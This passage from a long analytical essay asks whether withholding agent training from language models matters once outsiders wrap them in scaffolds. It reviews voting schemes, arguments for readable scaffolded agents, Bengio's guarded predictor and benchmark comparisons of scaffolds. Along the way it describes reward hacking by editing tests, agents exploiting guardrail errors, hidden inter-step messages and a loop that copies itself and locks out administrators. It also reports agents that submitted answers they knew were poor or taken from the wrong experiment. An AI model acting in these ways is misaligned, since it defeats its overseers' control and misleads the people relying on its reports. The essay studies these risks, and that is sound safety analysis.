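Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $\kappa$ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Larger models failed less overall, but their $\kappa$ was no closer to the human value. In February, Ord accepted the analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the assumption of a constant rate. He added that the length of task an agent can complete with 99% reliability is still very uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

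Even the falling failure rate may result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 25% of hard one-hour tasks and 81% of easy ones, and its failure rate stays constant within each kind. With equal numbers of each, it succeeds at 53% of one-hour tasks. At two hours, its success rates are about 6% and 66%, which average to 36%. A constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour average would predict only 28%. The agent therefore appears to grow more reliable as it works, but only because the long tasks it completes are mostly easy ones.

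In the single-author preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point and tries to get around it using repeated runs. The more closely two runs of the same task agree, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty, and the less room there is for a falling failure rate within each task. None of the main analyses clearly showed a falling rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, including GPT-5, the results pointed against a constant or falling rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify. In the newer data, the answer depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. A rising rate would fit the idea that errors compound, but it would also fit an agent's difficulties growing faster than the time a human needs.

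The shape of these curves is therefore weak evidence about whether agents recover from mistakes. METR found more direct evidence by reading transcripts from a sample of failed runs. Newer models adapted to mistakes much better than a GPT-4 model from 2023, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Agents still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information themselves. Adapting to mistakes is the habit that matters most to the training view, but the newer models also reasoned better, and the transcripts can't show which kind of training was responsible for the improvement.

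### Buying reliability with votes

A defender of scaffolding can accept all the arithmetic about errors and answer it with more arithmetic. Let the scaffold ask for each step three times and take the majority answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are right is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.99$ this is about 0.9997, which raises the success rate on a 100-step task from about 37% to about 97%. The outsider pays three times as much but does no training.

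The reply depends on conditions that don't always hold. The errors have to be independent, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share. The program has to be able to tell whether two answers agree. The task also has to divide into steps small enough that the model usually gets each one right. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally increased the number of steps a model could execute in one turn. One probable reason is that each vote was on a total the model had reached after many steps, so each attempt had had many chances to go wrong.

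Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the method to the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading reasoning models that tried to write out the whole solution had failed beyond five or six disks.

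The scaffold, which they call MAKER, used a separate model call for every vote on every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold collected answers until one was ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the right one wins is

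$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At $p = 0.99$, a lead of three votes would give about a 36% chance of getting through a million steps without an error, and a lead of four would give about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini, the model used, got far fewer than one step in a hundred wrong, so a lead of three was enough. The scaffold also threw away any answer that was too long or badly formatted, since those were often signs of confused reasoning, and it solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

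GPT-4.1 mini is a small model without reasoning training. Each call covered only one move, so the model never had to stay on course, and the scaffold kept the task going from one move to the next. This is the strongest published example of a loop replacing the habits that are supposed to come from training. But Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt and decided in advance what counted as a step. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from the insight needed to come up with a plan, which they leave mostly to future work.

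Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that step-by-step voting failed on a slightly harder puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces have to change places along a row. The models handled most moves easily, but on a few hard ones OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, and mostly made the same mistake. Voting makes an error on such a move more likely. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the wrong attempts all agree, a majority of three is right only about 35% of the time. No later step can undo the error, because every call starts afresh from the current position.

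A better scaffold repaired the method. When the first votes on a move disagree, the model works out several moves ahead, which can expose a bad move by its consequences, and then votes again. With this scaffold, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side, while strict step-by-step decomposition failed beyond 11. The improvement required no training, but a puzzle with 13 pieces a side takes only 195 moves, and the prompt included the winning strategy. The scaffold would also miss a mistake that the model makes every time, because the first votes would all agree.

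### Which real tasks look like the puzzle

This method suits tasks with a known procedure, a situation that can be described briefly, and steps that each have one right answer. Pushkin and Abbé suggest restructuring existing programs and translating mathematical proofs into formal language, since people often know the overall plan and the hard part is carrying out a long series of simple operations. Processing tax returns or benefit claims would be similar. For several of these tasks, a test or a proof checker can catch errors more reliably than a vote.

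Repairing an unfamiliar program is less like the puzzle. Which file to open next depends on the last error message, and two good engineers might type different commands that are both right, which a vote would count as a disagreement. The scaffold could use another model to check whether two answers are equivalent, but it would then depend on that model's judgement. Scientific research and running a business are even less like the puzzle, because much of the work is deciding what the steps should be and noticing when the plan no longer makes sense.

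The harmful uses that a developer might hope to prevent divide in the same way. Writing a different fraudulent letter to each of a hundred thousand people consists of many short jobs, which an outsider could organise with an ordinary loop. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer network and staying hidden there for weeks requires changing the plan whenever something unexpected happens, so a model that has never practised long tasks is more likely to fail at it.

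## The case that scaffolded agency is the safer kind

A developer who withholds agent training may be worried about misuse, where people use a capable agent to do harm, or about loss of control, where a system pursues aims that nobody gave it and its operators can't stop it. An outsider's loop brings back most of the danger of misuse, at least for tasks the scaffolded model can do, because whoever writes the loop also writes the goal. It may bring back less of the danger of losing control. If unwanted aims come mainly from training that rewards results, a model that never had such training might stay free of them inside a loop. Withholding agent training would then have reduced the risk of losing control, even if outsiders built a capable agent.

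### Agents made of readable steps

Christiano's reasons for thinking scaffolded agents safer don't depend on his forecast about how developers would build agents, which has not held up well. In his 2023 post, he traced most of the worry about AI takeover to optimising a large, opaque model for results. A program like AutoGPT instead takes one step at a time, and each step is one that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so what the model has learned about what people find acceptable influences every step. Nobody has to turn the goal into a numerical score that the system could learn to inflate.

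If training rewards a model whenever the failing test passes, the model may learn to edit the test instead of fixing the code. Training a model only to predict what a careful engineer would do next doesn't reward editing the test, though the model could still copy any examples of cheating in its training data.

Christiano also thought better scaffolds would let people reach a given level of performance with weaker models, which he considered less likely to deceive their trainers. If the parts of a system pass work to each other in plain language, people can also see what the system is doing and intervene at more points.

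His lesson from the overhang was almost the opposite of the one *The Agency Overhang* drew. He argued that if nobody improves scaffolds now, somebody will make all the easy improvements at once when the incentives grow. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better scaffolded agents would slow it by about half a day later, and that a day of preparation once AI systems were very powerful would be worth at least twice as much as one now. On those figures the gain and the loss roughly cancel, and the safety advantages made him tentatively favorable to better scaffolded agents overall. He was still reluctant to speed up their development deliberately.

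Habryka did not dispute that readable agents would be safer. He objected to the post because he expected end-to-end training on complicated environments to become the dominant approach. He called such training one of the worst ways to build AI if people want to align it (make it pursue the goals they intend). Christiano then made it clearer that he meant improvements to scaffolds. Developers later trained their agents, so Christiano's argument now applies better to a model whose developer has withheld agency than to most of the agents people can buy.

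### Where an agent's aims come from

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar case later that year in *On the future of language models* (2023). He describes three ways a system built from a language model could become an agent when the model itself is not one. The model might imitate an agent in its training text, which he treats as a minor concern. Fine-tuning for success at some task might select for agency, since agency helps with almost any task. This worries him most, because nobody would know what goals the selection had produced. Or a programmer might write the agency into a scaffold, with the goal, sub-goals and plans all in plain text. People could then read the system's thoughts and rewrite its aims, although the process that produces each thought would stay hidden inside the model.

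A readable scaffold is less reassuring when the model inside it has been fine-tuned for agency, because a model with goals of its own could have a reason to write misleading plans. Its log of plans and commands therefore deserves less trust than the same log from a model without agent training. This is probably the best argument in this group for withholding agent training, since it means the developer's choice still has some value after an outsider has built the loop.

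Cotton-Barratt warns that trying many scaffold designs on a narrow set of tasks and keeping whichever scores best is also a form of selection. It could produce a system that passes itself messages with a meaning people don't see, even though nobody has changed the weights. He thinks testing designs on a wide variety of tasks is less risky. Tuning a scaffold against a single benchmark is a small-scale version of the riskier approach.

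Reasoning training complicates the argument, because it can reward a model's final answers without scoring the reasoning behind them, as DeepSeek's did. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post written soon after the first reasoning models appeared, argues against using reinforcement learning to make models more capable and for pure language modelling instead. One reason, according to a comment on the post, is that a model rewarded for results will write whatever text helps to get them, whether or not the text reflects how it reached its answer.

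A reasoning model without agent training has therefore had some training on outcomes, but these were correct answers to questions rather than changes in the world, so it got less practice at steering events. But Christiano and Cotton-Barratt wrote before this kind of training became common, and the written thoughts of today's reasoning models may be a less reliable guide to the models' aims than the two writers had in mind.

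### Goals written in English

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) work out the safety case in more detail in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. By a language agent they mean a language model surrounded by a program that keeps the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in text files. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents all ran on GPT-3.5. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people to vote for him. Anyone could find his reason for doing this in his memory file.

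They argue that such agents avoid two well-known failures of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. A person can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model knows that flipping the brick doesn't count. In another experiment, a system learned to open chests with keys in a place where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected them for their own sake. A language agent would understand that extra keys are useless once there are no more chests to open.

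To show how much this might matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Given that someone builds AI with general human-level intelligence, he multiplies the probabilities that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that they permanently disempower humanity, and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe:

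$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second, which lowers the total from about 10% to about 0.05%. With much smaller reductions they get 1.9%. No measurement supports either set of reductions, so the calculation mostly shows how quickly moderately optimistic guesses about several steps multiply into a much lower total. It also assumes that people will widely use language agents instead of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In 2026 people mostly use a mixture of the two, in which scaffolding keeps readable records but the models inside it have had agent training.

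They also consider whether the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own, and think it would struggle to act on them. Nobody tells the model that its answers steer an agent, it keeps no memory between calls, and it could store a long-term plan only in a memory file that people can read. A commenter replied that developers would train special versions of their models to act as agents, and that the models would in effect learn from this training what they were for. They answered that this would be a different kind of system from the one they were defending.

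That is a fair answer, and it supports withholding, because the protection disappears when the developer adds agent training. But their claim that the model won't know its role is weak even if the model has had no such training. The scaffold that repairs the failing test gives the model explicit instructions for issuing commands, and a model that reasons well could probably work out the rest. The points about forgetting and readable memory are stronger.

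### Being able to choose

The same question came up in 2025, when Bengio and colleagues presented Scientist AI on an online forum and again acknowledged that bad actors could turn it into an agent. A defender of the approach replied in the comments that training methods lie on a spectrum. At one end would be a system trained on a company's stock price, taking many actions a second over several years. If competent at all, it would almost certainly be a powerful agent. At the other end are systems scored in training only on their outputs, not on the effects of those outputs. Someone might still be able to turn such a system into an agent "using a bit of scaffolding", but the defender thought it important that people who have it can also choose not to.

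The choice of whether to add scaffolding offers the most protection inside the developer's own organisation, where the most capable models run before anyone else can use them. It offers less once thousands of people have access, because each of them can choose differently. Even then, a model with no aims of its own would have no reason to resist someone switching off the scaffolding.

A critic in the same discussion thought the proposal drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A model that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player when somebody plays the moves it rates best. The critic also doubted that people could easily choose not to build an agent, because one can appear by accident whenever a model's answers regularly affect the world. Another commenter gave the example of asking an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) what code to put into a robot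 and then installing it.

The defender answered that an oracle chooses its answers because they are true, whatever people do with them. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so it will say something different if it expects people to resist. This distinction holds even if people always follow the oracle's advice.

However, the defender also accepted that a scaffold with feedback from the world could in principle produce dangerous agency in the same way that long training on outcomes can. This is a large concession, but it makes sense if the loop itself selects the actions. A program that always takes the action most likely to achieve the goal is choosing actions for their effects, even if the predictor behind it has no preferences. Christiano's argument covers a loop built on predicting what a sensible person would do next, but not this kind.

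Some of the disagreement is about words. In the discussion under *Quick thoughts on scalable oversight super human feedback*, one participant claimed that people probably wouldn't get agents for a long time without reinforcement learning or similar training schemes. When another objected that simple scaffolding could make a perfect oracle highly agentic, the first replied that they had meant to include scaffolding among those schemes.

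### Bengio's honest agent

By 2026, Bengio was presenting the ease of turning a predictor into an agent as an opportunity as well as a risk. On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he had focused too much on predictors that don't act. He now wants to build an agent from the predictor while keeping the safety guarantees. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said critics had once used this ease of conversion as an argument against Bengio's plan.

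The method starts by using the predictor to estimate, for each possible action, the probability that it will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold that society would have to set.

A clever agent might exploit the guardrail's mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if the guardrail wrongly cleared one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that searched through a million harmful actions would find about a thousand that the guardrail would clear. Bengio proposes using one neural network as both agent and guardrail and training the two functions together, so that the agent does not learn to favor actions the guardrail is unsure about.

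The published mathematics covers less than this. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse the predictor. They require "consequence-invariant" training, which means that training may reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data but never for what happens after people use its answers. They call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would make a specified harm too likely. Their main result is

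$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts to favor some over others, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards those errors. But they have not measured either number in a working system.

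They also state that the result does not cover misuse or the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the predictor. It therefore gives no guarantee to an outsider who builds a loop without the guardrail. Nor does it cover an ordinary reasoning model, which its developer has usually trained to imitate human text and then to please human raters. Bengio blames both kinds of training for hidden goals, so withholding agent training from such a model would not turn it into a Scientist AI.

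*AI Safety* (2026) proposes further checks. A scaffold might suggest installing a software patch and the predictor would forecast the consequences, but independent verification and operational controls would still surround the whole system. In his invited talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio describes a more modest use of the predictor, as a monitor for agents that people don't trust.

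Critics doubt that the honest agent would be competent. Wiblin pointed out that a year or two earlier, language models knew a great deal but struggled to navigate a web page until developers gave them a lot of extra training. Bengio replied that the predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without earning rewards for its own actions. The scaffold would then not have to supply all the practical skill. If a developer left those records out, an outsider's loop around the predictor would probably be clumsier.

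*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system that can't act will fall behind at science, because observation alone often can't distinguish a cause from a correlation. It adds that such a system might answer a question about curing cancer with a plan that includes building an agent. A commenter replied that people already describe causes in language, usually correctly, and that an AI could start from those descriptions. Bengio's answer is that the predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be, and an agent built on the predictor could then run the experiment under the guardrail.

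Nobody has yet tested the approach at full scale. Bengio said the mathematical guarantees require training a model from scratch, and that a competitive agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper but would lose the guarantees. LawZero, his nonprofit, had raised about $35 million from philanthropy at the time of the interview. He was confident that talks with governments would soon bring its funding into the hundreds of millions, which he considered enough for a proof of concept.

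### Whose goal is in the file

ChaosGPT's user typed in the goal of destroying humanity, so the model did not need any aims of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini leave cases like this out of their estimate, which covers only systems that people lose control of by accident. Bengio also says that his guarantee doesn't stop bad people from using an AI. He told 80,000 Hours that a small group using AI to take power was probably more likely than humans losing control, partly because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control.

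The same features that make a scaffolded agent less likely to be misaligned may make it easier to misuse. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, objects to the language-agent strategy because an agent that reliably does what a plain sentence tells it to do is also easier for malicious people to use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a similar tradeoff for advanced AI in general. The readability of an outsider's scaffold does little to reassure a developer who withholds agency mainly to prevent misuse, because in a case of misuse the person reading the scaffold is the criminal.

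The two dangers also overlap. Bengio pointed out that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. A careless user could do something similar by accident, for example by setting the goal of keeping a website running at all costs. A loop that picks whatever action is most likely to work might then rent more servers, copy itself onto them and lock out an administrator who tries to shut it down, even though the model itself has no desire to do any of this.

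Defenders of scaffolded agency can reply that the plan would appear in the log before the program carried it out. That helps only if the operator reads the log or pays for another model to check it, so it doesn't protect a user who turns on continuous mode and leaves the program unmonitored.

### When the records become training data

Every successful run leaves a record that somebody can use to train the next model. Outsiders might therefore produce the material for agent training that a developer has withheld. Christiano expected people to train models to do by themselves what they had achieved with a scaffold, and he favored doing so. To keep scaffolding's safety advantage, he wanted an overseer to judge each action on its merits, without rewarding the model for the action's results. He thought this would be about as safe as having the model imitate good examples.

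Outsiders may be less careful. The obvious way to build a training set for software repair is to keep only the runs in which the test passed. The next model learns only by copying text and never receives a reward, but the selection still favors whatever made the test pass, including any cheating. The defender of Scientist AI also conceded that a model could become an agent by copying one whose training had rewarded outcomes. Models trained on a scaffolded model's records therefore don't automatically share its safety advantage.

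## The same model in different scaffolds

Several teams have tested how much a scaffold matters by running the same model in different ones. The differences they found range from about 80 percentage points to none they could detect. Nearly all the models come from developers who train them to act as agents, so these studies mostly measure what a scaffold adds to a trained agent. A model without agent training might gain more from a good scaffold, because the scaffold could make up for more habits the model lacks. It might also gain less, if it used the extra tools and memory badly.

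### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that typically require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions. Starace planned three attempts at each question and registered the predictions before collecting any data.

One scaffold was a plain tool loop of the ReAct type. Another divided the work among a planner that split up the task, an actor that carried out the parts and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a plan without access to tools, then received that plan in a new prompt and had to carry it out.

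On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in the plain loop and 84% in the three-role scaffold, the largest gap in the study at 28 points. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. Extra structure could also lower scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model tested, got about 23% of the easier questions right when it had to write a plan first, about half its score in its best scaffold.

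Starace calculated the 28-point gap by leaving out Opus runs that crashed because of a software fault. Most of these runs were in the two structured scaffolds, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when Anthropic's service returned a certain error after trying to fetch a web page, so the excluded runs may not have been typical. The true gap probably lies between the two figures.

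The plain loop also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace lists this as a limitation, since the comparison can't separate the loop's effect from the tools' effect. This limitation matters less for the dispute about withholding agency, because an outsider chooses both the loop and the tools.

A more serious problem for that dispute is that Starace kept the models' reasoning mode off in every run to control costs. A separate planning step lets a model reason before it acts, as reasoning mode would. The structured scaffolds might therefore help less with a model that already reasons at length, which is the kind a developer who withholds agency would release.

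Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold, excluding crashed runs, was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on its scaffold at least as much as the weakest. A developer therefore can't assume that better models will make scaffolds irrelevant. Perhaps Opus could handle the easier questions in any scaffold, and the scaffold only mattered once the questions were hard enough.

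The scaffolds also affected recovery from errors, which people who favor the training view consider the hardest habit to supply from outside. On the harder questions, averaged over the five models, 38% of the plain loop's attempts that hit a tool error still ended in a correct answer. The figure was 57% with three roles and 51% with a separate plan, with no change to the weights. The rater may have caught some mistakes, though Starace could not establish this. The plain loop also made about 22 tool calls per attempt, against 9 and 6 for the other two, so each attempt had more chances to hit several errors.

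### Claude Code and Codex against plainer scaffolds

METR measures time horizons with fairly simple scaffolds, so people sometimes suspect that its results are too low. In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial coding agents would do better. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in METR's own plain loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold that prompts the model for advice before each action, generates several possible actions and has the model rate them. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised their agents for their own models, while METR's scaffolds were general-purpose.

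METR reported the comparison in terms of bootstrap samples, which are used to estimate how much the time horizons would vary with a slightly different set of test tasks. In the simplest form of bootstrap, a program draws tasks at random from the original set, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has drawn as many as the set contains. From five tasks called A to E, one sample might be A, C, C, D and E. The program then works out which scaffold has the longer time horizon on that sample, and repeats the process many times. If one scaffold is clearly better, it will have the longer time horizon in nearly every sample.

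Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7% of samples, a nearly even split. Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold, in 14.5%, so the evidence leaned towards Triframe, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These percentages don't measure how large the differences were. A result near 50% can mean that two scaffolds are equally good or that the test is too imprecise to separate them.

One possible explanation was that Claude Code needed more tokens, but when METR gave it four times as many, the time horizon barely changed. The commercial agents may also have been poorly suited to the test, because their makers design them for users who check in on the work, and in METR's test they worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor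 and submitted it anyway. METR thought that better prompting could bring moderate improvements. It also hadn't tested GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might work better in Codex.

The GAIA and METR results can both be true. METR compared scaffolds that already worked well, on tasks that mostly involve software. Starace compared a default loop with two more structured designs on questions about the web and files, and reported the best score minus the worst. That difference can't be negative, and chance alone will usually make it positive. Together, the results suggest that a badly matched scaffold can greatly reduce a model's performance, while replacing a decent scaffold with an elaborate one may improve it little. This helps outsiders, because they can download decent scaffolds for free.

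### Software repair

SWE-bench, the benchmark of software-repair tasks on which *mini-swe-agent* did well, has a public leaderboard with many combinations of model and scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared entries that ran the same model and found that the median gap between the best and worst scaffold for a model was 15.6 percentage points. The median gap between the best and worst model in the same scaffold was 12 points, so by this measure the scaffold mattered at least as much as the model.

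But different teams submitted these entries at different times, and a team that works harder on its scaffold probably also works harder on everything else. Even the same scaffold with the same model could score very differently on different dates. One company submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and then 314 of the 500 tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier findings that some SWE-bench tasks are impossible to solve. Such tasks limit how high any entry can score, which pushes the best entries closer together.

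*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a better-controlled test on a newer benchmark, in which three recent open-weight models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) attempted 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The only tool in *mini-swe-agent* was the command line, while Pi and OpenCode added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for differences between models and 0.3% for differences between scaffolds.

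One model, Inkling, did score 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds. For Kimi K3, the scaffold mainly changed the number of tokens used per solved task, which was 2.6 million in *mini-swe-agent* and half that in Pi. The difference would matter to an outsider on a small budget, but a well-funded one could pay for the extra tokens.

An average can also hide large effects that point in opposite directions. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared two scaffolds on 80 private coding tasks, which models were unlikely to have seen in training. With Claude Opus, the overall difference was only about one point. On the 61 tasks that involved an existing code repository, one scaffold did 9 points worse than the other, and on the 19 programming-contest problems it did 23.7 points better:

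$$\frac{61}{80}\times(-9.0)+\frac{19}{80}\times 23.7\approx -1.2$$

A different mix of tasks could have made either scaffold look better than the other. The study was also small, with uncertainty ranges of roughly 11 and 17 points, so it could have missed a moderate average difference.

A simple repair to a scaffold can sometimes improve an agent's results slightly. On SWE-bench, agents often committed their changes to the project's history before submitting them, so the grader received an empty patch. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ReCreate* that adding a check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. Their system looks for such repairs automatically. One agent reads the records of another agent's runs, works out why they failed, and edits the scaffold's prompts, tools or workflow. They report that the resulting scaffolds beat human-designed ones across 13 test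 settings. The method needs tasks whose results a program can verify, but where those exist, an outsider could use a model to do much of the work of adapting a scaffold.

### Dividing the credit

The smallest estimate of the scaffold's importance relative to the model's comes from a study of agents doing scientific research. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, such as running molecular simulations and identifying the ions in a solution. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b, each in two scaffolds. They then fitted a statistical model to predict success. Differences in reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation it explained, the scope of the task for 30.1% and the scaffold for 1.5%.

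These shares depend on how much the models and scaffolds in a study differ. The two scaffolds here were a plain ReAct loop and a similar loop with a structured interface for calling tools, while the three models differed widely in ability. Comparing two similar scaffolds will produce a small share for scaffolding, even if a bad scaffold could hurt performance a lot. If the study had compared three models of about equal strength in a good scaffold and a terrible one, the scaffold's share would have been much larger. The same caution applies to the 0.3% from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, although its scaffolds differed more.

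The 41.4% is more relevant to withholding agency than the 1.5%, because Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's reasoning ability from its answers to separate sets of questions. Skill at answering questions was therefore a good predictor of success inside a loop. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to improve a model's answers without making it a more capable agent. However, three models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from that of anything else the stronger ones had more of, including practice as agents.

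They also tried what they call an extreme form of scaffolding, copying steps from an earlier run into the model's record before it started. For tasks with a well-defined procedure, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the score. For tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as working out the structure of an unknown molecule, the model improved only when the record already contained almost the whole solution. As with the disk puzzle, a program can help with a known procedure but can't easily supply the judgement an investigation needs at every step.

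### Equal scores, different tasks

A scaffold can change what a model is able to do without changing its score. Nadgir and colleagues found this with CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent must install and run the code from a published scientific paper and report a particular result. They corrected faulty tasks, removed shortcuts and tested models on the resulting 39 tasks.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and CORE-Agent. But the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so it must have solved 6 only in OpenCode and 6 only in CORE-Agent, and 38 in at least one of the two. The scaffolds may not explain every difference, because the model had reasoning switched on in only one of them, and two runs in the same scaffold would probably have disagreed on a few tasks too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports the same general pattern,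 in which a new scaffold changes which tasks a system solves without making it better overall.

Someone who wants a particular task done can try it in several scaffolds and keep whichever result works. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in the set in at least one of the scaffolds tested. A score from a single scaffold therefore tends to underestimate what a persistent outsider can achieve. As with repeated attempts in one scaffold, the outsider must be able to recognise a correct result.

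The largest gap in the study was for GPT-5.4, which at medium reasoning effort scored 94.9% in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. In CORE-Agent, the model often tried to read answers off charts with its vision instead of taking them from the program's text output, but it did this much less in Codex. Opus 4.6 did not have this problem and solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, compared with 92.3% of them in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A free scaffold can therefore beat the developer's, but a scaffold that works perfectly with one model can do poorly with another of similar strength.

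For example, in one task a fault in CORE-Agent's setup left the links to the data pointing to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment. When Opus 4.6 met a similar fault, it replaced the broken links and solved the task. If the ability to recover from such faults comes mainly from agent training, a model without that training would need a more carefully built scaffold than trained agents do.

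### The home advantage

Developers can also train a model for a particular scaffold. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENCYBENCH*, tested models on long projects such as building a game from scratch, which took an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. On ten of these projects they compared their own general scaffold with the agent kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for outside programmers. The scores are percentages:

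| Model | Scaffold by Li and colleagues | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Opus 4.5 gained more than 20 points in Anthropic's kit, moving from well behind GPT-5.2 to well ahead of it. Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic trained the model to fit the kit's tools and prompts. They think the makers of GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2 may have done something similar, since both models also did best in Anthropic's kit. GPT-5.2 did only 1.3 points better in OpenAI's kit, and with ten projects a difference that small could easily be chance. METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a plain loop, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions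 from a single gap.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on simulated customer-service tasks and also found that their ranking depended on the scaffold. GPT-4o tied with one Claude model in one scaffold, tied with the other in a second and came last in a third. Each model attempted only 15 tasks per scaffold, so one extra success raised its score by almost 7 percentage points.

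In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 visual games, published a much larger effect for OpenAI's flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. In a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, it scored 99.9%, at a lower cost. The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness and 35.2% in the standard one. At low effort the gap was wider, at 98.0% against 17.5%.

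The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how losing this information hurt an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

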